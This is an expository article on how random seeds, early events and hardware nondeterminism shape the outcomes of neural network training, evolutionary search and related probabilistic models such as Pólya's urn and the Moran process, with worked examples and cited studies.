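# How random seeds and early events shape repeated training, evolutionary search and self-modification

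## What it means for a run to depend on its seed or its path

Many computer methods find a solution by making a long series of small changes, some of them random. Neural network training works this way, as does evolutionary search, which copies and alters candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Because of this randomness, two runs of the same method on the same problem can produce different solutions. How much the solutions differ is a separate question from whether chance events early in a run still affect its final result, though people often confuse the two.

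A program normally gets its random numbers from a generator, a formula that turns one starting number, the *seed*, into a long, random-looking sequence. The same seed gives the same sequence. A *run* is one complete execution of a procedure, and *replicates* are runs of the same procedure that differ only in their random choices. *Seed-dependence* is how much the outcome varies across replicates.

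### How training works, and where chance enters

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its *weights*. It takes an input, such as a photograph, and computes an output, such as a label. The *loss* measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples, and training lowers it step by step. At each step, the program computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way by the gradient times a small number, the *learning rate*. For example, if a network has a single weight *w* and the loss is (*w* − 3)², the gradient is 2(*w* − 3). With a learning rate of 0.1, a run that starts at 0 goes to 0.6, then to 1.08, and eventually settles at 3.

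Real training sets are too large to use in full at every step, so the program shuffles the examples and works through them in small *batches*. Each batch gives only a rough estimate of the gradient. One pass through the whole set is an *epoch*.

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists the usual uses of random numbers in training: setting the initial weights, shuffling the data, altering the examples (by flipping a photograph, say), and applying dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Some methods add others. A language model that trains on its own answers, for instance, samples those answers at random. Hardware can also introduce small variations that no seed controls.

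One seed often sets all of these, but researchers can give each its own generator and vary them one at a time. *The FID Lottery* (2026) did this for an image generator. Varying only the noise that this kind of model adds during training reproduced 77% of the full standard deviation in scores, varying only the initial weights 67%, and varying only the data order 51%. The squares of these fractions sum to about 1.3, but would sum to 1 if the contributions were independent, so the sources overlap. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a similar pattern for small language models: the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 with only the initial weights varying, 0.0072 with only the data order varying, and 0.0082 with both. Five runs per condition is too few to rank the sources, but varying either one alone clearly produces most of the spread.

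This may be why earlier studies disagreed about the main source of variation between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) cites two studies that attributed the variation to the initial weights, one that attributed it to data order, and one in which changing a single bit of the initial weights produced the full amount of disagreement between runs. Jordan replicated the single-bit result, though it depended on how long training lasted. If training magnifies any small difference, the source of that difference hardly matters.

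A compact notation covers all of this. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, treat training as one map applied over and over:

θₜ₊₁ = T(θₜ; ξₜ)

Here θₜ is the state of the run after *t* steps and ξₜ is the set of random draws for the next step. If every draw is fixed, the starting state determines the whole run. Earlier steps can affect later ones only through the present state. That state includes the weights, but *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also identifies the optimizer's state (such as running averages of past gradients) and the data sampler's state as carrying information about a run's past.

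### Evolutionary search in the same terms

In evolutionary search, the state is a population of candidates, which may be strings of bits, designs or whole programs. *Variation* makes new candidates by altering old ones at random or combining two of them. *Selection* favours the better candidates as parents of the next generation. *Inheritance* means that offspring copy most of their parents' features, so a change that survives becomes the starting point for later changes. *Fitness* is reproductive success in biology and, in search, the score that selection acts on. Random numbers affect the first population, the choice of parents and the mutations. Unlike a gradient step, a mutation has no computed direction, so the search gets its direction from the selection that follows.

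Two recent procedures have the same basic structure. In *program search by language models*, a language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator scores them, and selected versions go through the loop again. In *self-modification*, a system changes its own memory, code or weights, and later steps inherit the change.

Inheritance makes *lock-in* possible. A run is locked in when it reaches a state that it can no longer leave, or leaves only very rarely, though better states exist. Suppose a candidate is a block of three bits, where 111 scores 3, 000 scores 2 and every other block scores 0. The search holds one candidate, flips each bit with probability 1/20 to make a mutant, and keeps the mutant unless it scores worse. Whether a run finds 111 or 000 first is largely luck. A run at 000 can improve only by flipping all three bits at once, which happens on average once in 8,000 tries.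 With 500 generations left, it has about a 6% chance of escaping, while with 50,000 left it almost certainly will. Claims of lock-in therefore need to include a time span.

### Spread, divergence and lasting effects

Seed-dependence is the spread of end states across many replicates. Divergence is how fast two nearly identical states move apart, usually with all later random draws held equal. *Path dependence* is the lasting influence of early events, or of their order, on where a run ends. The test for it is to compare runs with and without some early event and check whether the two groups still differ long afterwards. Even examples with a single weight show that one of these properties can occur without the others.

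Replicates can end at different values even when early differences have no lasting effect. In the earlier example with loss (*w* − 3)², if every batch misestimates the gradient a little, the weight jitters around 3 for as long as training continues, and replicates stop at slightly different values. But each step shrinks any existing difference to 80% of its size, so after fifty steps only about 0.001% of it remains. The final spread comes almost entirely from the last few batches.

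If the loss is instead (*w*² − 1)², it has two equally good lowest points, at −1 and +1. Suppose one run starts at 0.001 and another at −0.001, both with a learning rate of 0.1. The distance between them grows by a factor of about 1.4 per step at first, and after 25 steps one is at 0.999 and the other at −0.999. The runs have diverged quickly and permanently, but their scores are identical.

Kwok and colleagues found something close to this in full-sized training. They copied a network at the start of training, changed as little as one weight in the copy, and trained both on the same batches in the same order. The pairs trained long enough to reach similar scores, but their weights ended in different *basins*. A basin is a region of weight space in which a straight line of low loss joins any two trained networks. The *loss barrier* is the greatest rise in loss along the straight line between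 two networks, above the interpolated loss of its two ends. In the one-weight example, the line from −1 to +1 passes through 0, where the loss is 1, so the barrier is 1. Other work suggests that curved paths of low loss connect most or all good solutions, so networks in different basins may still be connected.

Path dependence can also be present where replicates show no spread at all. If every replicate sees the same harmful data first, all of them suffer equally, and no number of new seeds will reveal the damage. Someone has to change the early data. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, did so with small image classifiers. One group began on the target task and the other on real images with random labels, after which both trained mostly on the target task until performance stopped changing. They measured the gap

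Δ(N) = lim ₜ→∞ [loss after the unrelated start − loss after the target start]

for networks with N weights, using the error rate as the loss for classifiers. Small networks kept a substantial gap, while for the largest it nearly vanished. Language models of 100 million to 1 billion weights also kept a gap when their first half of training was code, mathematics, German or Finnish and the second half mostly English. That comparison is less clean as a test of order, because the control models saw English in both halves and so had more of it. Harwani and Zheng consider each half long enough for the models to converge, which would limit the problem without quite removing it.

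Economists and political scientists faced the same confusions earlier. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, separates processes in which single outcomes depend on the past from those in which the long-run distribution of outcomes does. In his example of Early Stuart England, men took turns in elected office, so who held a seat in a given term depended on who had held it before, but over the long run each eligible man held it about equally often. Page also distinguishes path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions, which is a property of deterministic systems. In a path-dependent process, early random events shift the odds without settling the result. His usage is stricter than the definition above because he reserves "path dependence" for cases where the order of events matters and not just how often each occurs, a distinction central to formal models of lasting luck.

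An *early advantage* is a lead over other replicates partway through a run. If the lead persists, something early had a lasting effect, but not necessarily on the quality of the solution. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) counts the random split between training and test data as a source of variance. A replicate that draws an easy test set can lead from start to finish without being any better. Losing the lead does not rule out path dependence either, because two runs can reach the same score and still differ in everything else.

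### Four levels at which two runs can agree

Two finished runs may agree in their weights, in their outputs on each test input, in their average test score, or in their behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. Identical weights guarantee the rest if the network runs deterministically, and identical outputs on every test input guarantee the same average score. Otherwise, agreement in one of these respects guarantees almost nothing about the others.

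Two networks with different weights can behave identically. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. The units in a layer of 128 can be ordered in more than 10²¹⁵ ways. The distance between two networks' weights is therefore poor evidence that they behave differently, and researchers often try to match up the units before comparing the weights.

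Average scores also hide disagreement because they don't show which questions each model got wrong. Two models that each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly may miss the same ten questions or two entirely different sets of ten. *Disagreement*, also known as churn, is the share of inputs on which two models give different answers (*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, 2023), so here it can range from 0 to 20%. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned (trained further, on a specific task) one language model with five seeds. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85.05% and varied little between seeds, but an average pair of models disagreed on about 5% of the questions. Their results for another task, MRPC, appear more dramatic, but the figures are inconsistent. They report 90.34% average accuracy and only 52.33%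 of items that both models in a pair get right, but two models with that accuracy must both be right on at least about 81%.

Some disagreement is expected. Jordan gives a short proof of Jiang and colleagues' result that, when a training method is *calibrated* across runs, the expected disagreement between two replicates equals the average error rate. Calibration means that, for example, among the images that 30% of replicates label "cat", 30% really are cats. With a calibrated method that is 94.4% accurate, two replicates would differ on about 5.6% of inputs, even if every replicate had exactly the same accuracy.

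A run's history can affect its individual outputs and internal activations even when its average score looks nearly path-independent. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, started pairs of small networks from identical weights and taught them to read handwritten digits. One network saw the digits 0–4 first and then 5–9, and the other saw them in reverse. Both then trained on the same batches of all ten digits, with the optimizer's state reset so that only the weights could carry over effects of the earlier training. In 16 of 20 pairs, the accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but the two networks still disagreed on about 3% of test images, and their internal activations differed measurably. In a longer test with five pairs, 50,000 shared updates did not remove the difference. The study is small, uses an easy task and has no matching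 figure for pairs that differ only in seed, so the 3% shows that an effect of order persists but doesn't show that it is large.

Training puts little direct pressure on how a network handles inputs unlike its training data. Suppose every square in a training set is red and every circle is blue. A network that sorts by colour and one that sorts by shape will agree on every training example and every similar test image, but they will disagree on a red circle. In the experiments in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), changing the data order or the initial weights did not affect accuracy on familiar data but did affect it on unfamiliar data, and the two changes mattered about equally.

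### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models can prove that a mechanism makes early luck last or fade under stated assumptions, but whether a given network or population meets those assumptions has to be tested empirically. Repeating a run with the seed fixed measures the variation that the seed does not control, and any claimed effect of the seed has to be larger than that variation. In *The FID Lottery*, 24 repeats with everything seeded still varied, with a standard deviation of 0.047, compared with 0.438 when all the random sources changed.

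Replicates with new seeds directly measure how much the outcome depends on the seed, but they do not identify which event in a run led to its outcome. A small set of replicates can also miss rare outcomes. If one run in twenty goes wrong, five replicates will all look fine 77% of the time. A *branching experiment* tests for causes by copying a run partway through, changing one thing in a copy, and comparing the final results. The finding applies only to that change at that moment, and the same change made later may have no effect.

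Biologists can do something similar with living populations by freezing samples and restarting evolution from them, though they have no seed to hold fixed. In simple search problems, runs take little compute and the best answer is often known, so a researcher can see whether a run is stuck below it. Self-modifying agents and program search by language models usually take much more compute and have no known best answer. When a few of these runs level off at different scores, the cause could be lock-in or stopping too soon.

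## Mathematical models of when early luck lasts

In a simple enough mathematical model, we can determine exactly whether a run is stuck or merely slow. The models below come from probability theory, economics, population genetics and the study of language. They are far simpler than a neural network, but each isolates a mechanism that makes chance events last or fade.

### Pólya's urn

An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, a ball is drawn at random and returned with another ball of the same colour. Each red draw makes later red draws more likely, which is called *reinforcement*. According to Pemantle (2007), *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, Pólya used the urn to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things.

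Red's share of the balls settles to a value in every run, but that value differs between runs. If the urn starts with *a* red and *b* blue balls, the final share *x* has a probability density proportional to *x*^(*a*−1) (1 − *x*)^(*b*−1). With one ball of each colour, this density is flat, so a final share near 0.03 is as likely as one near 0.5. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) points out that in this case the number of red draws is also uniformly distributed at every step. After ten draws, for example, each possible number of red draws from 0 to 10 has probability 1/11.

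The formula also shows how much an early lead matters, because an urn partway through a run behaves like a new urn with the same contents. After one red draw, the urn holds two reds and one blue, and the chance that red ends in the majority is 1 − (1/2)² = 0.75. After 8 reds in the first 10 draws, it holds nine reds and three blues, and the chance is about 0.97. The first draw has this much influence only because the urn starts with just two balls. If it started with ten of each colour, one red draw would raise the chance of a red majority only to 0.59.

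The order of the draws doesn't affect their probability. Red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and blue, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. By a theorem of de Finetti, the draws therefore have the same statistics as tosses of a coin whose bias was chosen at random before the first toss. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) explains that Bayesian statisticians use the urn in this second sense, to model learning about an unknown share rather than a process that really changes over time.

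Because of this equivalence, no number of recorded runs can distinguish the urn from the coin, even though early leads last for different reasons in each. In the urn, an early leader tends to stay ahead because its early draws raised the odds of later ones. With the coin, it tends to stay ahead because the coin was biased toward it from the start, and the early tosses are only evidence of that bias. An intervention can distinguish the two. Forcing the urn's first draw to be red raises red's expected final share from 1/2 to 2/3, while forcing the coin's first toss to be heads has no effect on later tosses. Forcing a later draw has a smaller effect, and by the hundredth draw it raises red's expected share only to about 0.505. Yet someone who only observes that the hundredth draw was red, and knows nothing else about the run, can predict a red majority with the same 75% confidence as someone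 who saw only a red first draw.

The long-run result changes if each draw adds α balls of the drawn colour and a smaller number, β, of the other. Pemantle reports that red's share then always tends to 1/2, even if α is 1,000 and β is 1, but this can take an extremely long time. A draw that brings the urn to *T* balls multiplies the share's expected distance from 1/2 by 1 − 2β/*T*, which approaches 1 as the urn fills. With α = 9 and β = 1, the number of draws has to grow about 32-fold to halve the expected distance. With α = 1,000 and β = 1, it has to grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁵⁰, so an early lead would last through any run that anyone could carry out.

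Reinforcement can also be stronger than in Pólya's urn. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to W(*x*), where *x* is the number of balls of that colour. If the sum 1/W(1) + 1/W(2) + 1/W(3) + … is finite, then from some point on every draw is the same colour. Under Pólya's rule, W(*x*) = *x*, the sum is infinite and both colours keep appearing forever. With W(*x*) = *x*², the sum is finite, and if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the first colour drawn takes every later draw in about 54% of runs.

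### Competing technologies

Markets can show the same winner-takes-all pattern. Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can lock an economy into one that is not necessarily the best. His earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the model in detail.

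Buyers arrive one at a time, and each chooses technology A or B for good. Half are of type R, who naturally prefer A, and half are of type S, who naturally prefer B. They arrive in random order. If *n*A and *n*B people have already adopted each technology, the payoffs are:

| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R | *a*R + *r n*A | *b*R + *r n*B |
| S | *a*S + *s n*A | *b*S + *s n*B |

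When *r* and *s* are positive, returns are increasing. Type S buyers switch to A once A's lead, *n*A − *n*B, exceeds (*b*S − *a*S)/*s*. After that everyone chooses A, so its lead keeps growing and its share tends to 1. Similarly, everyone chooses B once B's lead exceeds (*a*R − *b*R)/*r*. Until either threshold is crossed, each buyer follows their natural preference, and A's lead rises or falls by one with equal probability. A's lead is therefore a random walk between two *absorbing* barriers, states that the process can enter but never leave.

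A's chance of winning is the distance from the current lead to B's barrier, divided by the distance between the barriers. Arthur's working paper and a later restatement, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, both put the distance to A's barrier in the numerator, which gives B's chance. Suppose a buyer's natural preference is worth 9.5 units and each earlier adopter adds 1 unit. A technology then locks in, and is certain to win, once it is ten adopters ahead, which takes 100 purchases on average. The first purchase gives its technology only a 55% chance of winning, compared with 75% for the first colour drawn from Pólya's urn. A technology reaches a 75% chance when it leads by five adopters.

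If returns are constant or diminishing, the market share tends to one half whatever the order in which buyers arrive. With constant returns, the lead still tends to grow. After 10,000 purchases it is typically around 100 buyers, which puts the leader's market share only half a percentage point above one half. Whether early luck has lasted can therefore depend on whether one measures the lead in buyers or as a share.

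Lock-in to a worse technology can happen without luck. Suppose all buyers are alike, A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and B is worth 8 plus 1 for each earlier adopter. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later buyer chooses A for the same reason. After fifty purchases A is worth 15, whereas B would have been worth 58 if those buyers had chosen it. Every replicate ends this way, although each buyer chose the option that was worth more at the time.

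The result depends on returns continuing to rise. Arthur notes that if returns level off, both technologies can survive. His historical examples are weaker than his mathematics. He calls the QWERTY keyboard plainly inefficient for touch-typing, but the figure he gives, that the rival Dvorak layout is 35% faster, is only a reported one. The model shows how a market could lock in an inferior keyboard, but showing that this happened with QWERTY would require evidence about typing speeds.

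### Selection and chance in a population

Arthur's market keeps growing, and nobody replaces an earlier choice. In a biological population of fixed size, every new individual takes another's place, so even a better variant can vanish. The *Moran process*, a standard model of this, has a population of *N* individuals. At each step, one individual reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces an individual chosen at random. Suppose one mutant has fitness *r* and everyone else has fitness 1. With no further mutation, the mutant's lineage eventually either takes over the whole population, which biologists call *fixation*, or dies out.

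*Fast and asymptotic computation of the fixation probability for Moran processes* (2015) reviews the derivation. However many mutants there are, a loss of one is 1/*r* times as likely as a gain of one. Let ρ be the chance of fixation from a single mutant. Going from no mutants to one raises the chance of fixation by ρ, going from one to two raises it by a further ρ/*r*, the next raises it by ρ/*r*², and so on. Together these increases must sum to 1, since fixation is certain once all *N* individuals are mutants. Hence

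ρ = (1 − 1/*r*) / (1 − 1/*r*ᴺ)

and for a neutral mutant, with *r* = 1, ρ = 1/*N*.

With a 10% advantage in a population of 100, *r* is 1.1 and ρ is about 0.091, so the better variant is lost about 91% of the time. *On the Fixation Probability of Superstars* (2012) notes that ρ tends to 1 − 1/*r* as the population grows, so a larger population barely changes the result. The paper also shows that ρ can be higher when individuals are placed on a network that limits which ones can replace which.

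The variant is most likely to be lost while it is rare. When only one copy exists, there is a 48% chance that the next change in its numbers will eliminate it. With ten copies, its chance of fixation is 61%, and with 25 copies it is 91%. Early luck therefore determines whether the variant becomes established, after which selection largely determines what happens to it.

A worse variant can also take over by chance, particularly in a small population. A single mutant with a 10% disadvantage takes over a population of 10 about 6% of the time, but it takes over a population of 100 only about three times in a million. Shrinking a population to save computing time therefore makes such takeovers more likely.

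### Chains of learners

Inheritance doesn't have to preserve early accidents. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses *iterated learning*, in which each learner in a chain hears some utterances, infers a language and produces new utterances for the next learner to learn from.

Each learner uses Bayes' rule. The *prior*, P(*h*), is the probability the learner gives hypothesis *h* before hearing any data. The *posterior*, P(*h*|*d*), is the probability after hearing data *d*, and is proportional to P(*d*|*h*) × P(*h*). Griffiths and Kalish first assume that learners *sample* from the posterior, so a learner who gives a language a posterior probability of 0.8 adopts it 80% of the time. Under broad conditions, the probability that a learner far down the chain speaks a given language then equals that language's prior probability, whatever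 the first learner spoke.

For example, suppose two languages have different words for the same object. All learners give the first language a prior of 0.7 and the second 0.3. Each hears a single word, and speakers use the wrong word 10% of the time. A learner who hears the first language's word gives that language a posterior of

0.9 × 0.7 / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.955

and a learner who hears the other word gives it 0.206. After a speaker of the first language, the next learner therefore adopts it with probability 0.9 × 0.955 + 0.1 × 0.206 ≈ 0.88. After a speaker of the second, the next learner adopts the first with probability 0.1 × 0.955 + 0.9 × 0.206 ≈ 0.28. The previous speaker's language makes a difference of 0.88 − 0.28 = 0.60, so the first speaker's influence shrinks to about 60% of its size with each generation.

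| Generations after the first speaker | Chance of the first language if the chain began with it | Chance of the first language if the chain began with the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

To prove this in general, suppose the current speakers' languages already follow the prior. The probability of hearing data *d* is then P(*d*), the average of P(*d*|*h*) over the prior. The next learner adopts *h* with probability equal to the sum of P(*h*|*d*) × P(*d*) over all possible data, which is P(*h*), so the next learners' languages also follow the prior. If the chain can get from any language to any other and doesn't cycle with a fixed period, its distribution approaches the prior wherever it starts.

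The probabilities converge, but individual chains never settle on one language. In the example, the first language lasts about eight generations at a time and the second between three and four. At any point late in the run, about 30% of replicates have the second language, so the outcome still varies by seed even though the starting language no longer matters.

Better transmission makes the first speaker's influence last longer. If each learner hears three words instead of one, that influence shrinks by only 11% per generation. If learners hear one word but speakers err only once in a thousand times, the influence takes about 145 generations to halve. With no errors and no overlap between the languages, each language is an absorbing state, so the first speaker's choice lasts forever.

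The result changes when learners choose the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling. With the same numbers, a single word outweighs the prior, so every learner adopts whichever language matches the word they heard. Each language then passes on correctly 90% of the time, and in the long run both are equally common despite the 0.7 prior. The influence of the starting language shrinks by 20% per generation, so early events matter for longer than with sampling. But if the prior for the first language is 0.95, one contrary word can't outweigh it. The learners' bias then locks the chain into that language from the first learner on, whichever language the first speaker used.

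Learners who choose the most probable hypothesis can also exaggerate a weak bias. Suppose half of what speakers say is consistent with both languages. A learner who hears such an utterance always chooses the language with the higher prior. With the same 10% error rate, that language ends up with a probability of 0.92, whether its prior is 0.55 or 0.85.

An experiment with people gives the theory some support. In *Iterated Learning* (2007), Kalish and colleagues had participants learn relationships between quantities from one another's answers, and the results converged on the learners' biases as predicted. The mathematics assumes that all learners share the same prior and learn only from the previous learner's output. Mixing in fresh outside data breaks the second assumption, so the prediction may not hold for language models trained on such data along with their own output.

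### What makes luck last

Whether early luck lasts depends on more than reinforcement. In both Pólya's urn and the neutral Moran process, a share of 60% today means an expected share of 60% at every later time. But each draw can change the share in the urn less as the urn fills, so the share can settle anywhere. In a Moran population of size *N*, the share always changes by 1/*N* when one variant replaces the other, so chance keeps moving it until one variant is gone. In Arthur's market, a lead past a certain point produces further gains. Early luck fades when each step pulls a lead back towards a common value, as the prior does in a chain of sampling learners, and it fades sooner when the pull is stronger.

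An absorbing state makes early luck permanent, but only if nothing can bring back the lost alternatives. The end states of the Moran process are absorbing because the model sets the mutation rate to zero, as *Counterintuitive properties of the fixation time in network-structured populations* makes explicit. With mutation, they are long-lasting but not permanent. Suppose a population of 100 consists entirely of the worse variant, and one birth in 100,000 produces a mutant with a 10% advantage. Counting 100 births as a generation, such a mutant appears once every 1,000 generations on average and has a 9% chance of taking over, so the average wait for a successful one is about 11,000 generations. If mutations in the other direction are equally common, a return to the worse variant takes about 140 million generations on average. In the long run, the population therefore has the better variant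 almost all the time, whichever variant it started with.

If variation keeps re-entering at a steady rate, a run will eventually reach the better state, and only the timing is uncertain. Restarting a search can have the same effect. After 1,000 generations, about 91% of replicates would still have the worse variant, but after 100,000 generations, only about one in 10,000 would never have left it.

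## Repeating a training run with the seed fixed

Two training runs with the same seed often end with different weights, even though fixing the seed fixes every random number that the program draws. Computers round the results of arithmetic, the rounding depends on the order of the operations, and modern hardware can change that order from one run to the next.

### Where the difference starts

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real formats keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. In *Defeating Nondeterminism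 in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of the correct total of zero.

Most training uses graphics processors (GPUs), which split a long sum among many cores. In an *atomic add*, each core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on the order in which the cores finish. Many routines avoid this by storing each core's part separately and then adding the parts in a fixed order. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. Atomic adds are more common in the *backward pass*, the part of a training step that computes the gradient, so training is harder to repeat exactly than running a trained model once.

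The order can also change when the software switches to a different *kernel*, a GPU routine for one operation. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) counts roughly ten algorithms for one step of a common image-processing layer in a single version of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network routines. Some software times the candidates and uses the fastest, so a small delay can lead to a different choice. A different model of GPU can also change the order, because it has a different number of cores to share the work.

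Training on many machines adds a source of variation that can be much larger than rounding. In asynchronous training, each worker computes a gradient and applies it without waiting for the others, so the result depends on timing, which the seed doesn't control. In the earlier example, the loss is (*w* − 3)², the learning rate is 0.1 and the weight starts at 0. If a second worker reads the weight after the first has updated it, the two updates bring the weight to 1.08. If both read it before either updates it, each adds 0.6 and the weight reaches 1.2.

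### How training magnifies it

MLPerf, an industry benchmark, measures how long a computer system takes to train a network to a set quality. In one of its early tasks, MiniGo, a network learned Go on a 9 × 9 board by playing against itself until it could predict 40% of the moves in human reference games. Mattson and colleagues found that the number of epochs this took varied considerably between runs, even with the same seed. They list kernel selection, rounding and asynchronous updates as general causes of variation, but don't attribute the MiniGo result to any one of them. MiniGo is probably more sensitive than a task with fixed data, because the network trains on its own games, and a rounding difference that changes one move also changes the rest of that game. To reduce the effect of this variation, MLPerf required five runs for vision tasks and ten for the others, and took the mean after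 dropping the fastest and slowest.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen measured how small a difference has to be before training stops magnifying it. They trained a 14-layer network to sort small photographs into ten classes, using two NVIDIA V100 GPUs and 500 epochs per run. For each source of variation, they trained 100 networks with everything else held fixed. They then did the same, changing only one randomly chosen first-layer weight by the smallest amount the 32-bit format allows.

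| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Average disagreement between two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random changes to the images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN's own nondeterminism | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Two runs that differed only in the tenth decimal place of a single weight reached accuracies of 41% and 31% after three epochs, and 90.1% and 90.0% by the end of training. The networks in the table nevertheless disagreed on about one test image in ten. When the first 50 epochs were identical and only the later ones varied, the accuracies spread almost as widely as when training varied from the start.

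The size of the effect depends on the network and the task. For linear models, which have no hidden layers, a one-bit change altered no test predictions, much as in the (*w* − 3)² example, where each step shrinks any difference. On handwritten digits, a one-bit change produced 0.30% disagreement, compared with 0.56% for all sources together. For a larger network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the figures were 20.6% and 20.7%, though from only 20 runs each.

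Runs on different GPU models differ for a similar reason. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, used the same software, seed and deterministic settings on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Runs on one type repeated exactly, but runs on different types ended with different weights. These differences were much smaller than those from changing the data order, which seems to conflict with the table above. Training length may explain this, since their runs lasted at most 100 epochs and Jordan found that the effect of a one-bit change depends on how long training lasts.

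### Exact repetition when a model generates text

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At a setting called temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token, so it needs no random numbers. Thinking Machines Lab still got 80 different answers when it gave a model with 235 billion weights the same request 1,000 times at this setting. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

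A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects how its kernels group their additions. The same request can therefore get a different answer when the server is busier. Atomic adds did not cause this variation, since this part of the computation normally uses none. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels to be *batch-invariant*, meaning that they do each request's additions in the same order whatever else is in the batch, and all 1,000 answers became identical. In a speed test on one GPU with an 8-billion-weight model, the new kernels increased the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 to 42 seconds.

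The number and type of GPUs matter too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing either can alter answers at temperature 0, particularly in models that reason at length before answering, because one early difference can change all the reasoning that follows. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add numbers in the same tree-structured order within and between GPUs, which made the results identical to the last bit however many GPUs shared the work.

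Others have looked for methods that lose less speed. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches so that the kernels always receive inputs of the same shape, which lets them keep most of their usual optimizations. *Detent* (2026) fixes the information that the software uses to choose kernels and claims nearly normal speed. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), however, argues that making training and serving match exactly would sacrifice the speed gained from batching and low-precision arithmetic.

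### Exact repetition in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A fast inference engine usually generates the answers, while a separate program computes the gradients. The two programs round numbers differently, so the same weights give slightly different probabilities in each. Training therefore updates the model using answers from what is effectively a slightly different model.

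Thinking Machines Lab compared three ways of handling this mismatch while training an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics problems. With no correction, the reward collapsed partway through the run. Training went smoothly when both programs produced identical bits, and also with *importance weighting*, which adjusts each update for the difference in probabilities. Exact agreement was therefore enough for stable training in this test, but not necessary. Each method was run only once, so the results don't show how often training would collapse without correction.

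Repeating a whole reinforcement learning run requires control of both the program that generates answers and the one that trains the model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes two independent runs of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model, with identical training curves. The developers combined batch-invariant kernels with a separate seed for each request, a fixed method of communication between GPUs, and an older attention kernel whose backward pass is deterministic. In tests of the two main attention libraries on one NVIDIA H200, deterministic generation took 24% to 46% longer than normal generation, with an average of 34%. These figures don't include any slowdown in the training steps.

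Large developers now use such methods too. DeepSeek's technical report on its own language model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes batch-invariant and deterministic kernels for every stage from initial training to public use. In the backward pass, each group of cores gets its own storage for partial sums, and a later step adds them in a fixed order. DeepSeek calls the overall slowdown minimal. The company values exact repetition mainly for debugging, because engineers can replay a sudden jump in the loss and look for the operation that caused it.

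### Checking that a claimed run took place

Someone who pays a company to train a model may want proof that the company used the agreed data and didn't stop early. The simplest check is to repeat the training and compare the weights, but an honest company that used a different type of GPU would fail it. If the check allows small differences, a dishonest company can hide changes within the tolerance.

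Srivastava and colleagues made exact comparison possible across their three GPU types. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most differences. But two GPUs may still compute, say, 2.4999 and 2.5001, which round to 2 and 3, so the trainer records which way it rounded in such borderline cases and the auditor copies those choices. With this method, training gave identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. At over 90 megabytes per step, the records for the 100-epoch image run would take up about 7 terabytes, although the auditor has to correct only about 25 values per step.

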